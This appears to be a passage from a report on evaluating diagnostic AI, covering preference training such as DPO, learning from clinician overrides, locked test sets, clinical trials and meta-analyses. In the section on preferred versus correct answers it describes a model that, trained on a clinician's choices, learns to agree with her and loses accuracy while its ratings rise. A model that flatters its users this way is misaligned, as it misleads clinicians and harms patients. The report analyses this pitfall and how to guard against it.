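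Language models need an extra step, because they write text instead of scoring a fixed list. One method trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and then trains the first to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes this for AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with choices from both people and language models. The other common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, give the formula, which in plain notation is

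loss = −log σ( β × [ log(new(A) / old(A)) − log(new(B) / old(B)) ] )

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. New(A) is the probability that the model being trained writes A, and old(A) is that probability before training. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how sharply the loss changes with the value in the bracket. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket equals log 4 and, with β at 1, σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

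Kim and colleagues tried nine versions of DPO on two models that read medical images. Accuracy on questions about images rose every time, but ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised it by a similar amount. On one model, accuracy went from 38.7% to 41.0% with fine-tuning and 42.0% with the best version of DPO. Most of the preferences used for training did not come from doctors, and in several versions GPT-4o wrote the rejected answer by planting errors in the correct one. *MedLLM* (2026) found something similar in a very small model, where DPO widened the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers but hardly changed accuracy. DPO seems to strengthen distinctions a model can already make, without adding medical knowledge.

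A clinician's choice between two reports is also imprecise, because it applies to the whole text even when the reports differ only in the word "no" before "fibrosis". Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, therefore build pairs that differ only in the clinically decisive words, and report better results than with DPO. *ProMedical* (2026) likewise finds that choices between whole answers are too coarse for medicine and inconsistent between reviewers.

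The best-documented use of real physicians' choices is *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians from a group of 111 chose between two answers written by language models. GPT-5.1 then drafted a checklist of what a good answer to each question should contain, and two physicians had to agree on the final version. The work took 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question, and cost $15,173.

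Training a small model on the results raised its score from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard part of HealthBench, a test that marks answers to health questions against checklists. That is a large gain for the money. But the training also rewarded answers that satisfy a checklist, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying checklists. The score also doesn't measure whether doctors diagnose better with the model's help.

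### Preferred answers and correct answers

Training a model on people's choices between answers makes it more likely to give answers they prefer. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians entered their own questions and chose between answers from two language models, making 1,571 choices in all. They gave reasons for only 153 choices, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length made no clear difference once the analysis adjusted for the model and the formatting. Bold type and lists did make a difference.

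Clinicians may care about accuracy and see no difference in it between two answers, which would be reasonable if both were right. But a model learns from their choices, not their motives. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians preferred a model trained on simulated patients to the version without that training in 87.6% of 97 cases, and the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. The paper takes the lack of a significant difference as confirmation that the training did not harm accuracy, but a small loss could easily have gone undetected in 97 cases.

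Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, found that doctors preferred the slightly less accurate of two versions of a model. They trained the first version on 8,201 patient records, then produced the second by training it further with rewards for matching the recorded treatment, which raised average accuracy from 76.69% to 77.14%. When doctors compared answers to 100 cases without knowing the source, they chose the first version 51.2% of the time, the second 26.2% and the treatment that the patient's own doctor had chosen 22.7%. The doctors could hardly have noticed so small an improvement, and they rated the two versions' diagnoses about equally accurate. The first version's clearer reasoning was a fair reason to choose it, although Liu and colleagues call the result a paradox.

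The more serious problem is a clinician who prefers answers that agree with her. The invented clinician from earlier gets 75 of 100 patients right alone, and the AI gets 90. If she always picks the answer that matches her own diagnosis, a model that learned her preferences perfectly would agree with her every time and fall to 75. Its ratings would rise with each update because it would seem more helpful to her. A clinician's choices are therefore useful for learning how to present an answer, but for the diagnosis itself a team should use something she didn't choose, such as a biopsy result or a verdict from specialists who have not seen the AI's answer.

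### Learning from overrides

Overrides are common and take clinicians no extra time. A review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, treat each override as a choice between the tool's advice and the clinician's action. They sort overrides by cause, using a heart failure drug as an example.

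| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The patient isn't taking his medicine, and the record doesn't show it | The data that the model receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor sees that the patient's potassium is too high | The model's view of the right action |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug today | Nothing |
| Local rule | The clinic wants a cardiologist to sign off first | The information about the clinic |
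| Skill | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The support offered to her |

Only the second type should move the weights directly. If 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a drug because they are unsure how, a model that counts refusals will conclude that the drug is a bad idea and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues guard against this by adding the clinician's skill to the logistic formula:

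probability of preferring own action = σ( β(skill) × (value of own action − value of advice) )

where β(skill) = β₀ + β₁ × skill, and skill runs from 0 to 1. With β₀ at 0.2 and β₁ at 1.8, and an action worth one point more than the advice, a fully skilled clinician would prefer it 88% of the time and an unskilled one 55%. An override from the second clinician is close to a coin toss, so it barely moves the model.

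The sorting is sensible, and a developer could use it now. The skill score is more doubtful. Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the software has to infer both the cause of an override and the clinician's skill from patterns of behaviour. If a junior doctor spotted something that her seniors missed, her override would count for little. The framework also lets the right action depend on how the clinic is paid, which makes no sense for a diagnosis. The company developed the framework during real use but has not yet published results.

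For a graph-based tool, the first row is probably the most useful. If the GP rejects idiopathic fibrosis because she knows the patient takes amiodarone, which the record omits, retraining on her rejection would teach the model something false about patients who don't take the drug. A team can learn why GPs override the tool by asking about a small sample of overrides, instead of requiring a reason every time. Acceptances need the same caution, because a clinician who accepts 95% of all advice, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, provides almost no information for retraining.

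### Disagreement and unequal voices

Reviewers make mistakes, and adjudication, a procedure for settling their disagreements, removes some of them. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%. The gain depends on independence. Suppose that 15% of records mislead all three, perhaps because the drug list is out of date, and that the reviewers err independently on the others. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 84% of the time.

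In Lyu and colleagues' data, all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. Three independent reviewers who were each right 82% of the time would produce that figure, and their majority would be right 91% of the time. But reviewers who shared a preference for long answers could also agree that often, and a team can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind it has. Physicians are still worth asking, because their choices matched those of the ordinary users who first rated the answers only 60% to 64% of the time.

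A majority vote also discards disagreement. One alternative is to train the model towards 0.67 when clinicians vote two to one. For a diagnosis, it is better to send split cases to a fourth person with more information, such as the scan or the pharmacy's list.

The most active users distort the feedback in a different way. If five of 50 GPs send in 80% of the corrections, and those five run a lung disease clinic, the model will learn that breathless patients usually have lung disease. It will then be more likely to miss heart failure in the other 45 GPs' patients. Capping the number of corrections from each clinician helps, as does asking randomly chosen GPs about randomly chosen patients. MedArena's clinicians averaged between four and five choices each, and all had signed up to compare chatbots.

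### Losing old skills

A model retrained on a batch of corrections can get worse at things the batch doesn't cover, because retraining changes weights the model also uses for those things. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. In Liu and colleagues' study, the version trained with rewards improved slightly on standard IVF and on treatment with genetic testing. On a third type, in which a laboratory injects a single sperm into the egg, its score fell from 0.721 to 0.687 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a drop that the average score didn't show.

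DPO did more damage in the same study. It raised accuracy in choosing the treatment from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the share of cases in which the model named at least one of the right initial diagnoses fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. The choice of training pairs may partly explain the drop. Liu and colleagues used the recorded answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one, even in 300 cases where the model had already chosen the right treatment. In those cases, training pushed the model away from answers that were largely correct. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off. One version of DPO made a model's image captions more complete, raising their score from 9.1 to 12.2, but lowered the score for its X-ray reports from 15.8 to 11.0.

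The usual protection is to mix old cases into every round of training and to hold the weights near their previous values:

loss = error on new corrections + error on a sample of old cases + μ × sum of (new weight − old weight)²

A large μ protects old skills but makes the corrections less effective. The team has to find a workable value by trial, using a test that covers the old skills.

### Testing an update before release

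Each update should go through the same steps:

1. Collect. The software stores each piece of feedback with the case, the type of feedback, the clinician and the version of the model and graph.
2. Adjudicate. Reviewers who have not seen the AI's answer check the corrections and drop the ones that came from a lack of time or a local rule.
3. Retrain. The developers train a copy of the model on the new corrections and a sample of old cases, and leave the working version alone.
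4. Compare. Both versions diagnose the same locked test set, a collection of confirmed cases that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions.
5. Decide. The team releases the new version or rejects it, by rules that it wrote down before it saw the results.

The locked set matters because a model can improve on the cases it has seen without improving on others. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on improved answers to 3,000 health questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting gain. The diabetes participants chose their versions by the test score, so that score was no longer an independent measure of performance. Liu and colleagues describe running their model on both training and test records to build the pairs for further training. If test records ended up in those pairs, the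 later scores are too high.

Graphs make it easier to spoil a test set by accident. In a patient-similarity graph, a test patient's diagnosis can leak to the model through neighbouring patients, so the software must hide that diagnosis during training. When one person has several nodes, as with repeated blood counts, all of them must be on the same side of the split. The team should also keep the graph fixed while comparing weights.

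The comparison has to cover groups of patients as well as the total. This invented update would look like a success on its average.

| Confirmed diagnosis | Cases | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 200 | 164 | 172 |
| Asthma or chronic bronchitis | 180 | 147 | 153 |
| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | 80 | 62 | 66 |
| Drug-induced scarring | 40 | 27 | 19 |
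| All | 500 | 400 | 410 |

The new version gets ten more patients right overall, but it misses more than half of those whose drugs are scarring their lungs. Those patients have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because stopping the drug may help them. If the new version fixed one of the 40 cases and broke nine, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Small groups often won't give so clear a result even when the harm is real, so the rule should set a limit in cases, such as "no more than two extra misses in drug-induced scarring", and use significance tests only for the total.

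A locked test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time the team rejects a version and tries again, it learns a little about which changes improve results on that set, and after a dozen rounds it is in much the same position as the participants with the diabetes data. Replacing part of the set with recent confirmed cases every year would slow this down, provided that the tool's own advice did not influence those diagnoses. Regulators may have their own rules about which updates need approval.

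When the team rejects an update, it should keep the corrections. It can retrain the model, leaving out one batch at a time, to find which batch caused the misses. In the invented case, the likely cause is a batch from practices where drug lists are often incomplete, and the team would fix those lists before retraining on those patients again.

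## Testing whether clinicians decide better with the tool

A locked test set measures only the model's own answers. A GP who reads those answers may ignore a right one or adopt a wrong one, so researchers have to give the tool to clinicians and compare their diagnoses with a baseline to see how it affects their decisions. Most trials of this kind have tested language models or image-reading tools.

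### Three arms and a fair baseline

A full test of a breathlessness tool needs three diagnoses for the same or similar patients: the GP's alone, the GP's with the tool, and the tool's alone. Nobody can establish complementarity without the tool-only arm. It adds little cost to a live trial because the software can store its diagnosis where the GP can't see it, and nobody uses that diagnosis to treat a patient.

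GPs in the GP-alone arm need access to whatever they normally use, such as reference books and search engines. ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, illustrates why. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic disease. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for medical use in Europe, and half used ordinary resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also reports how well the physicians did before they consulted anything.

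| | Correct before | Correct after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | – | 33.3% | – |

Accuracy rose by 11 points among physicians who used the software and by 12 among the control group, who looked things up in the usual way. Without the control group, the software would seem to have raised accuracy.

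Prof. Valmed did save nearly two minutes per case, which a GP would value if accuracy held up, but the trial was too small to establish that. With about 120 answers per group, a rough calculation puts the true difference in accuracy anywhere from 14 points worse with the software to 10 points better. Physicians with the tool also became more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 points to 24.

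The number of cases matters as well as the number of doctors. Prof. Valmed on its own scored exactly one third, which is what it would score if it solved the same one of the three cases every time. Testing three other diseases could have given a very different result.

An AI-only arm can change the conclusion drawn from a trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and ordinary resources or with ordinary resources alone. The median scores were 76% and 74%, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 by itself, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30). The small difference between the two groups of physicians therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had little to offer, only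 that the physicians who had it mostly didn't benefit from its better answers. In Everett's later study, physicians gained more from working with a purpose-built version of GPT-4.

A person working with a tool can also be more accurate than either alone. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. They may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, though that is a guess.

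Many studies have each clinician work both with and without the AI, which removes differences between clinicians from the comparison, so fewer are needed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Forty-two used such designs, and 36 also reported the AI's performance alone. Clinicians who see the same case twice may remember it. Li and colleagues (2026) gave physicians the same orthopaedic cases twice on one day, and warn that recall may have affected the results. Leaving several weeks between sessions reduces this risk, and using different cases of equal difficulty reduces it more.

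In live practice, a GP can't forget what she has learned from the tool. Once it has prompted her to ask every breathless patient about medicines, she will presumably ask patients in the control group too. A trial can avoid this by assigning each clinician, or each practice, to a single arm.

### From a right diagnosis to a healthier patient

The breathless man's case has three levels of outcome. The first is accuracy, which depends on whether the GP names drug-induced scarring. The second is the treatment decision, which depends on whether she then asks his cardiologist about replacing the amiodarone. The third is whether his lungs are better a year later than they would otherwise have been, which is the purpose of the other two. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded.

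Researchers mostly stop at measuring accuracy. Strong and colleagues' review included 73 diagnostic studies that reported numerical results, and 39 of them used accuracy as their main measure. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, four measured what happened to patients.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using an AI image reader found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

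If the ordinary arm had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 that appeared before the next screening, then the AI arm, with 12% fewer of these later cancers, would have 23. Those 23 would be 19.5% of a total of about 118, leaving about 95 found at screening. So radiologists with AI found roughly 21 more cancers at screening for every three fewer that appeared later. Some of the 18 additional cancers may be dangerous ones caught early, and some may be slow ones that would never have harmed the woman. Only longer follow-up can separate them. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, which is worth having even if the health benefit turns out to be small.

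*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of a language model in ordinary consultations. It tested AI Consult, the checking tool at Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. The trial randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. GPT-4o read the notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

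Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, p = 0.13).

The raw totals and the adjusted figure therefore point in opposite directions. One likely reason is that the two arms had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. If such clinics also had more treatment failures for unrelated reasons, the raw totals would hide a benefit. The adjustment is sound practice, but because the direction of the result depends on it, the trial is best read as finding no clear effect.

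In 2,000 visits, the odds that expert reviewers gave the officers' diagnosis a better rating were 74% higher with the tool, and ratings of the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the model's own writing.

The red alerts partly explain why better notes did not lead to fewer failures. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, at least 521 of the unjustified decisions departed from it, and in at least 439 of those the advice was safe and appropriate.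 Under-use of the advice seems to have done more harm than following it blindly.

The outcome measured, treatment failure within 14 days, may also have missed some of the benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who referred an infant with a heart murmur and credits the tool for catching it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says the child would have gone home without the tool, and he might well have had no treatment failure in those 14 days.

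OpenAI had earlier reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult in a study of 39,849 visits. Both sets of results can be right, because most people who visit a clinic recover within two weeks whether or not the notes contain a mistake.

### How many patients, and how much harm

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is

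patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This gives about 2,300. Patients of the same officer resemble each other, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would, and the researchers multiplied by 1.5 to allow for it. With a further allowance for losing 10% of patients, the total is about 7,700 for both arms. They aimed for 9,000.

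Expecting the failure rate to halve was optimistic. The trial's estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, roughly a fall from 2% to 1.5%. By the same formula, detecting a fall of that size would take about 36,000 patients. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that detecting an effect on hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000.

Whether a test is feasible therefore depends on the outcome chosen. Suppose GPs identify the right cause of breathlessness within six months for 60% of patients, and a team hopes to raise this to 70%. The formula, with the same allowances, gives a sample of about 1,200 patients. A regional group of practices could recruit that many, though the test would not measure whether patients' health improved.

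Rare harm is even harder to detect. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But an event that happens to none of *n* patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is about one in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the tool's arm. That assumes the reviewers would have recognised every harm the tool caused. At that rate, a chain with a million visits a year could have more than 600 serious adverse events caused by the tool each year. Agweyu and colleagues themselves say that the absence of a difference does not establish equal safety.

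Before the trial, a team should therefore write down the largest increase in harm it would accept, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. It should also list each patient whose clinician dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the advice. Everett's trial found this in 8% of cases in one arm, although average accuracy rose.

### Including cases where the AI is wrong

Ordinary cases include few where the tool is wrong, so a test should add more of them and then weight the results to match the mix found in practice. Without the weighting, the conclusion can reverse, as in this invented test where the tool is wrong in half the cases.

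| | GP alone | GP with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool gets right | 75% | 85% |
| Cases the tool gets wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Simple average of the test | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Weighted for a tool that is right 90% of the time | 73.5% | 80.5% |

The tool looks harmful in the simple average but helpful in the weighted one. The report should include both rows above the averages, so that a practice whose patients differ from those in the test can calculate its own weighted average. With these figures, the tool stops helping if it is right less than two-thirds of the time.

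Real errors the tool has made are better test material than invented ones. Developers of a graph-based tool can also remove a true edge, such as the one from a drug to lung scarring, and let the software produce the resulting ranking and explanation.

### Stages and reporting standards

It would be wasteful to begin with 9,000 patients. A sensible order for the breathlessness tool is as follows.

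| Stage | What happens | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The tool stores a diagnosis for each new patient, and GPs don't see it | Whether it copes with real, incomplete records |
| Written cases | GPs diagnose with and without it, including cases it gets wrong | Whether they can tell good advice from bad |
| Small live study | A few GPs use it with patients while researchers watch | Whether it fits the consultation, and what goes wrong |
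| Randomised trial | Practices or GPs work with or without it | Whether decisions and patients do better |

Two standards set out what researchers should report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small live studies. Its items include how clinicians used the system, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed anything during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the general standard for reporting randomised trials. Its added items include which version of the algorithm the trial used, how the team handled poor or missing input, what part the clinician played and how the team analysed the system's errors.

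Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, so readers can find out that the model was the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and look up the full instructions it received. The version matters because another practice may install a newer model under the same product name. However, a trial can satisfy every item in either standard and still have a weak design, for example because it has no AI-only arm.

### What the pooled studies show

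Six reviews have tried to summarize the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some of the tasks were medical, but others included classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was from an earlier generation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies, all in healthcare. Strong and colleagues cite the latter review's finding that AI can augment clinicians but that full complementarity is uncommon, and *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the finding similarly.

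Two reviews cover language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Tretow, Ergon and colleagues covered another year and included preprints. The first version of their review, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 15 studies, and the update, reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), has 42. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) is limited to randomised trials and includes five, four of them on reading images. Strong and colleagues mapped 140 studies of all kinds without pooling their results.

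Several of these use Hedges' g or a similar measure, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. If GPs' scores typically vary by 15 points around their average, a g of 0.2 is a gain of 3 points.

| Review | Evidence | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, pair against human alone | 106 experiments | g = 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
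| The same, pair against the better of the two | 106 experiments | g = −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 52 clinical studies | Augmentation in general, complementarity uncommon | – |
| Wang and colleagues, accuracy | 2 studies | 1.59 times as many correct | 0.08 to 32.74 |
| The same, scores for diagnosis and management | 2 studies | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 |
| Tretow, Ergon and colleagues | 42 studies | g = 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
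| *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* | 5 randomised trials | 0.18 (similar to g) | 0.003 to 0.36 |
| Strong and colleagues | 140 studies | 86% positive | Not pooled |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues found a clear gain when they compared the pair with the human alone, and a clear loss when they compared it, in the same experiments, with whichever of the two did better alone. The second baseline is also slightly unfair to the pair in small tests. If a GP and a tool are both right 80% of the time and each diagnoses a separate set of 50 cases, the better of their two scores will average about 83% by chance.

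When the humans were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments tested people on classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found no significant effect from showing explanations or confidence.

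Strong and colleagues' 86% is the share of studies with positive results, whatever each one measured, so a survey in which doctors liked a tool counts the same as a reading test with hundreds of cases. Only 87 of the 140 studies compared people with and without AI, and 76 of those were positive. The other 45 positive results came from studies that made no such comparison. The reviewers warn against treating the figure as a measure of effect, and think the literature probably over-represents positive results.

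Wang and colleagues' accuracy result is compatible with anything from a twelvefold fall to a 33-fold rise. Two studies are too few to show how much results vary between studies. Their second result looks firmer, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. They also found factual errors in about 26% to 36% of notes written with language models, even where the quality of the notes had improved.

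The review of five randomised trials ought to be the strongest evidence, but its figures don't fit together. It gives 0.381 for the four imaging trials and 0.022 for the fifth, which had 58 of the 12,657 participants. The combined figure is 0.182, though such a small trial could hardly pull the average down that far. Removing one trial also makes the overall result non-significant. The review rates the certainty of its evidence as moderate, which seems generous.

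Tretow and colleagues' estimate is probably the best available for language models, because it draws on the most studies and changed little (from 0.20 to 0.22) as their number nearly tripled. Most of those studies used simulated cases or are preprints, and the benefit varied with the specialty and the model. A GP practice can reasonably expect a good language model to bring a small average gain in accuracy on written cases, but it should not expect the same gain from a knowledge graph or a patient-similarity graph, or in everyday practice.

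Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence. This is some evidence against having the GP answer first, but it comes from comparing groups of studies, which may also have differed in their tasks and tools. A team that tests both orders with its own GPs can't be sure of the result in advance.

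### Agreement with specialists and graph-based tools

No randomised trial seems to have tested a knowledge graph or graph neural network in live diagnosis. DiagLink's small study used volunteers who played patients, and BREATHE has only a trial plan. In their survey of biomedical knowledge resources, Zhang and colleagues name the lack of standard benchmarks as an unsolved problem, so even the tools' performance without clinicians is hard to compare.

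Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in 1984 to rank diagnoses using explicit medical knowledge, stored as profiles of diseases and findings. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* reports that DXplain did better than language models, and suggests combining the two. That comparison predates current models and tested the software, not doctors using it.

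Developers of graph-based tools often have to settle for a cheaper test, in which they run the tool on old records and count how often it agrees with the specialist team that made the diagnosis. This is a natural choice for scarring lung disease, because a team of lung doctors, radiologists and pathologists usually makes the final diagnosis. But even high agreement is weak evidence that clinicians decide better with the tool.

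| | Team: idiopathic fibrosis | Team: another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: idiopathic fibrosis | 65 | 15 |
| Tool: another cause | 5 | 15 |

The tool agrees with the team on 80 patients. A program that always answered "idiopathic fibrosis" would agree on 70. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.38, or 0.47, which most researchers would call moderate. The tool missed half of the patients with another cause, the group that might benefit from stopping a drug.

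Even perfect agreement with the specialists would not show that the tool improves decisions. The old records contain the scan and perhaps the biopsy, which the specialists ordered because they already suspected scarring. A GP at the first visit has only the patient's cough, a stethoscope and a drug list. If the notes also contain the team's thinking, the tool may only be repeating it. And if GPs would refer the same patients anyway, even a tool that always matches the specialists would not change referrals. Agreement is a good reason to proceed to the silent run, where the tool works only from what the GP knew on the day.

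### Should a stronger AI decide alone?

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies up to June 2024 and put generative AI's diagnostic accuracy at 52.1%. Few people would have let AI diagnose patients alone at that accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then, and there is now a serious case for letting them decide alone.

Suppose a future tool is right about 96 of 100 patients and the GP about 75. Both are right about 73, only the GP about two, only the tool about 23, and neither about two. Even if the GP keeps the two answers that only she got right, the pair beats the tool alone only if she accepts at least 22 of its 23 corrections. The clinician in the earlier 100-case example accepted 12 of 21. As tools improve, there are fewer errors for a GP to catch, but each good correction she rejects still means one more wrong diagnosis.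 Vaccaro and colleagues' result for stronger AIs is consistent with this, as is the claim in the August 2026 JAMA article that a physician's supervision may make an AI's decisions worse.

The first of three replies is about accountability. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. Thirteen of the papers in Strong and colleagues' review hold that the clinician remains responsible, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This is a strong reason for somebody to be answerable, but a weaker reason for that person to decide each case again, since a hospital or a manufacturer could answer for a tool as they do for other equipment. Holding the clinician responsible can also backfire, because a GP who signs off a ranking she can't judge takes the blame without having any control.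 Strong and colleagues point out that her legal responsibility doesn't by itself prevent mistakes.

Another reply is that GPs do better with unusual patients. The two patients whom only the GP gets right may have incorrect records, or may say something at the door that never reaches the software. That is plausible, but patients with rare diseases are unusual too, and a language model's training text covers far more of those diseases than a GP will ever see. The tool may well be better than the GP at assessing a rare drug reaction, provided that somebody has entered the drug.

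The strongest reply seems to be that, in most tests of AI alone, a clinician has already done part of the work. A written case contains the findings that somebody thought to look for, written up clearly and with the irrelevant ones mostly removed. *Beyond autonomy* makes a related objection to AMIE, Google's chatbot, which outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation, but in text, with unlimited time and no real patients. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that recent models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possibilities, which is where a GP begins. Lopez and colleagues found that clinicians' reasoning can also improve the model's answer, although part of that gain probably came from copying.

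These conclusions could change, since DiagLink already takes the history itself and a tool that could also request tests would depend less on the GP's notes. For now, the Swedish results justify giving AI a larger share of mammogram reading, where it sees the same image as the radiologist and the question is narrow. For undiagnosed breathlessness, nobody has shown that a tool working from ordinary GP records does better than GPs who use it.

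The silent run could show that. Specialists who had not seen the tool's answers would confirm the diagnoses, and the team would compare the tool's stored list with what GPs decided with its help. If the tool alone were clearly more accurate, the practice could no longer use accuracy to defend the GP's veto and would have to rely on the other two replies.

The clinician and the tool can also each do part of the task. In almost every experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the human and the AI both made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts from the start. In those, the pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the estimate is very uncertain (g = 0.22, −0.42 to 0.87). For the breathless man, the tool might check without being asked whether any medicine on his list can cause lung damage, while the GP finds out which of them he actually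 takes.

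## Monitoring the tool and its users after release

A trial measures a tool at one moment. After release, the patients change, clinicians change how they use the tool, and the tool's advice begins to affect the records that could show whether it still works. The evidence on these changes comes from models that predict risk from hospital records, image-reading tools for colonoscopy and a language-model system in an emergency department, not from graph-based tools.

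### How a tool can look better than it is

Suppose a group of practices uses a tool to pick out breathless patients who may have scarred lungs. An accidental feedback loop can start in four steps:

1. The tool flags some patients.
2. GPs send the flagged patients for a CT scan, and scan few of the others.
3. The scans supply the diagnoses in the records. A patient who never has a scan stays in the records as someone without scarring.
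4. The team judges the tool against those records, or retrains it on them.

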